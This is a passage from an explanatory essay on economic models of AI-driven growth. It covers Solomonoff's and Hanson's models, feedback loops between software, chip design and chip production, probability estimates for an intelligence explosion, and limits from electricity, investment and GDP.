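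Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before then, because computers might not keep getting cheaper. He still expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. But his model leaves out the growing difficulty of research. The number of researchers behind Moore's law rose 18-fold while the pace of progress stayed steady. Under his equations, progress would have become 18 times as fast.

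Solomonoff's budget never grows. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, lets the economy buy as many computers as are worth having. In his simplest model,

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

*Y* is output, *A* is general technology, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. *L* is labour, which can come from people or from computers intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years whatever the economy does. As long as people do all the labour, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once computers can replace them, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and growth rises to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs always need people, and those jobs keep a fifth of labour's weight in the formula, output doubles every 27 months.

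Both results depend mostly on what happens to hardware. The table applies other assumptions to the same equations.

| Hardware | Solomonoff's research community after 11 years | Hanson's economic growth once computers replace workers |
|---|---|---|
| The number of computers is fixed | No larger | 2% a year |
| People buy more computers, but prices never fall | 2.1 times as large | 4% a year |
| Prices keep halving on a fixed schedule | 4.3 times as large | 45% a year |
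| Prices fall faster as machines do more | Infinite | No steady rate, growth keeps accelerating |

The bottom row for Hanson comes from a variation in which producers learn from experience, so computers get cheaper as more are made. Moving one percentage point of labour's weight from people to computers, from 25 to 24, was enough to end steady growth there. That such a small change had such an extreme effect is a reason to distrust the exact numbers. It also explains why Hanson kept falling prices separate from growth in his main model, which he meant to be conservative.

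Hanson also assumes that new computers are available instantly and never wear out. Despite these unrealistic-sounding assumptions, the amount of computing in his 45 percent economy grows only about 2.2-fold a year, while the real stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. The real stock can grow this fast because AI started as a tiny part of the economy and is taking a larger share of investment each year.

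### Research fields that help one another

Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more automated software researchers. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model an economy with many such links, which they call an innovation network. In the technological feedback loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of discoveries.

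Two feedback loops can accelerate research together even if neither could alone. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chip design, and each field has returns of 0.6. Doubling the cumulative research on software then makes the software about 1.5 times as efficient. If chips don't improve, the laboratory has 1.5 times as much research capacity, but the next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes longer. If chips also become 1.5 times as good, capacity rises 2.3-fold, and the next doubling comes sooner.

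| Doubling of cumulative research | Software improves alone | Software and chips both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 21 months | 9 months |
| 5th | 36 months | 7 months |

The two returns of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which is more than one. The example assumes that new chips replace old ones at once.

When the links between fields differ in strength, the condition for accelerating growth is expressed with a matrix. Cunningham and colleagues define each entry as the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when another field's technology improves by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the links, exceeds one.

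In the example, software that is 1 percent better supplies 1 percent more research, but discoveries also get harder, so software progress speeds up by only a third of a percent. Chips that are 1 percent better speed up software progress by 1 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, software progress speeds up by 1.33 percent, and so does chip progress. For the growth rate to stay steady, progress has to speed up by only 1 percent, so growth accelerates. The largest eigenvalue is 1.33, compared with 0.33 for either field alone.

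### When revenue buys the chips

The economic loop works the same way, except that money adds chips instead of research improving them. Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, and 1 percent more effective compute raises that revenue by φ percent. In a simple model with no other inputs, progress accelerates if

*r* + φ > 1

With *r* at 0.8, φ has to be more than 0.2, and AI companies may already be well above that. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about eightfold, so revenue has doubled about half as often as effective compute. That suggests a φ of roughly 0.5, although some of the revenue probably came from better marketing and from customers learning to use the products.

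φ is probably far smaller for the whole economy than for one company, because a company can grow by drawing spending away from other things and the world can't. As long as AI chips earn about 1 percent of income, 1 percent more effective compute raises world output by only about 0.01 percent. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. The loop could become much stronger as AI takes over more work, unless slow tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

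The economic loop can also work without better algorithms. More chips can make AI more capable, which raises output and pays for still more chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine these effects in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the simulation still reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. That 5 percent can matter because, if software feedback is already nearly strong enough, a small contribution from other sectors raises total feedback above the threshold of one.

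The six-year date is less certain than the mechanism because it depends on the uncertain value of *r*. The simulation is still a good reason not to treat an *r* slightly below one as proof that AI progress would fizzle out, since that conclusion holds only while hardware and hardware research stand still.

### Three loops and their odds

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide AI progress into three loops, in which AI can write better software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. In a companion note, they judge how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration.

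| Loop | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | About 50% | About 3 months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 75% | Many months to make the new chips in large numbers |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 90% | Years to build new factories |

The estimate for chip technology starts from evidence that each doubling of all research inputs has doubled computing power per dollar about five times. Thinking accounts for perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, so doubling it alone yields about three doublings. More computing power also lets developers train more capable models, which raises the returns to six, and the growing difficulty of discoveries lowers them to four. That is far above the threshold, but the estimated probability is only 65 percent because some experts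 think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

Chip production gets the highest odds because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Returns are then one even without new inventions, and any improvement in the robots raises returns above one. Scarce raw materials could lower returns again, though innovation has usually more than made up for such shortages.

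If the three judgments were independent, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough would be about 97 percent. The three researchers give 90 percent, partly because the same problem could weaken several loops. For example, if greater intelligence helped little with research, all of them would be weaker. They call their analysis a rough research note, and their odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The ranking is more convincing than the percentages, because copying a working factory is more familiar than making endless discoveries.

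The feedback loop most likely to sustain growth will probably start last. Software companies already have data on how their researchers work, and they can test a program without building anything physical. Chip engineers often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, which leaves little data for an AI system to learn from. Automated production also needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow compared with other parts of AI.

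### How long does hardware stay fixed?

An analysis of the software loop can treat hardware as fixed only while hardware growth adds little compared with software progress. At recent rates, the stock of chips grows by about a third in the three months it takes to train a new model. If software became ten times as efficient in those months, it would contribute more than three doublings of effective compute and the new chips less than half of one, so ignoring the chips would introduce little error. But if software improves 2.5-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, the chips contribute more than the software even over three months.

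When AI designs better chips, factories can start making them within weeks, but the new chips matter little until there are many of them. Based on the growth of Nvidia's AI revenue, Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would shorten that to about seven months. Treating hardware as fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for the first few months after a new design, but not for two years.

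In the production loop, the number of factories stays roughly fixed for several years, but the number of chips keeps growing. Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total stock to 20 million. Even with no new factories or better designs, selling another 13 million each year would have increased the stock by about two thirds in 2026 and by 40 percent in 2027. AI might also find ways to build factories faster.

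### What could stop the chips from multiplying

Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of what the world is likely to invest in AI in 2026 alone, so opposition has so far affected where companies build more than how much.

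Electricity could become a harder limit. If AI computing uses 30 gigawatts today and that figure doubles every year, it will need almost 1,000 gigawatts in five years, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. More efficient chips would delay that point, but new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

Money could run short sooner if investors lose confidence. They supply most of what AI companies spend, so the economic loop currently depends more on expected revenue than on actual revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing for a leading training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation of models may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may cut their spending sharply. They would keep using the chips they already have, but their hardware would be much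 closer to fixed, and progress would depend more on algorithms.

Even if every investment pays off, spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Suppose AI investment starts at 1 percent of world output and doubles every year until it reaches 10 percent, which takes just over three years. If its share of output then stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy. With economic growth of 3 percent and chips that become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the stock of computing power would eventually grow by about 34 percent a year, instead of more than tripling. If *r* is below one, the long-run growth rate of software would fall to about a quarter of what today's chip growth could support.

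Faster economic growth would only partly solve this problem. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the stock of computing power would grow by only about 69 percent a year. For it to keep tripling every year, chips would also have to become about 2.5 times as cost-effective annually. That would require a feedback loop in chip technology far stronger than any in the industry's history.
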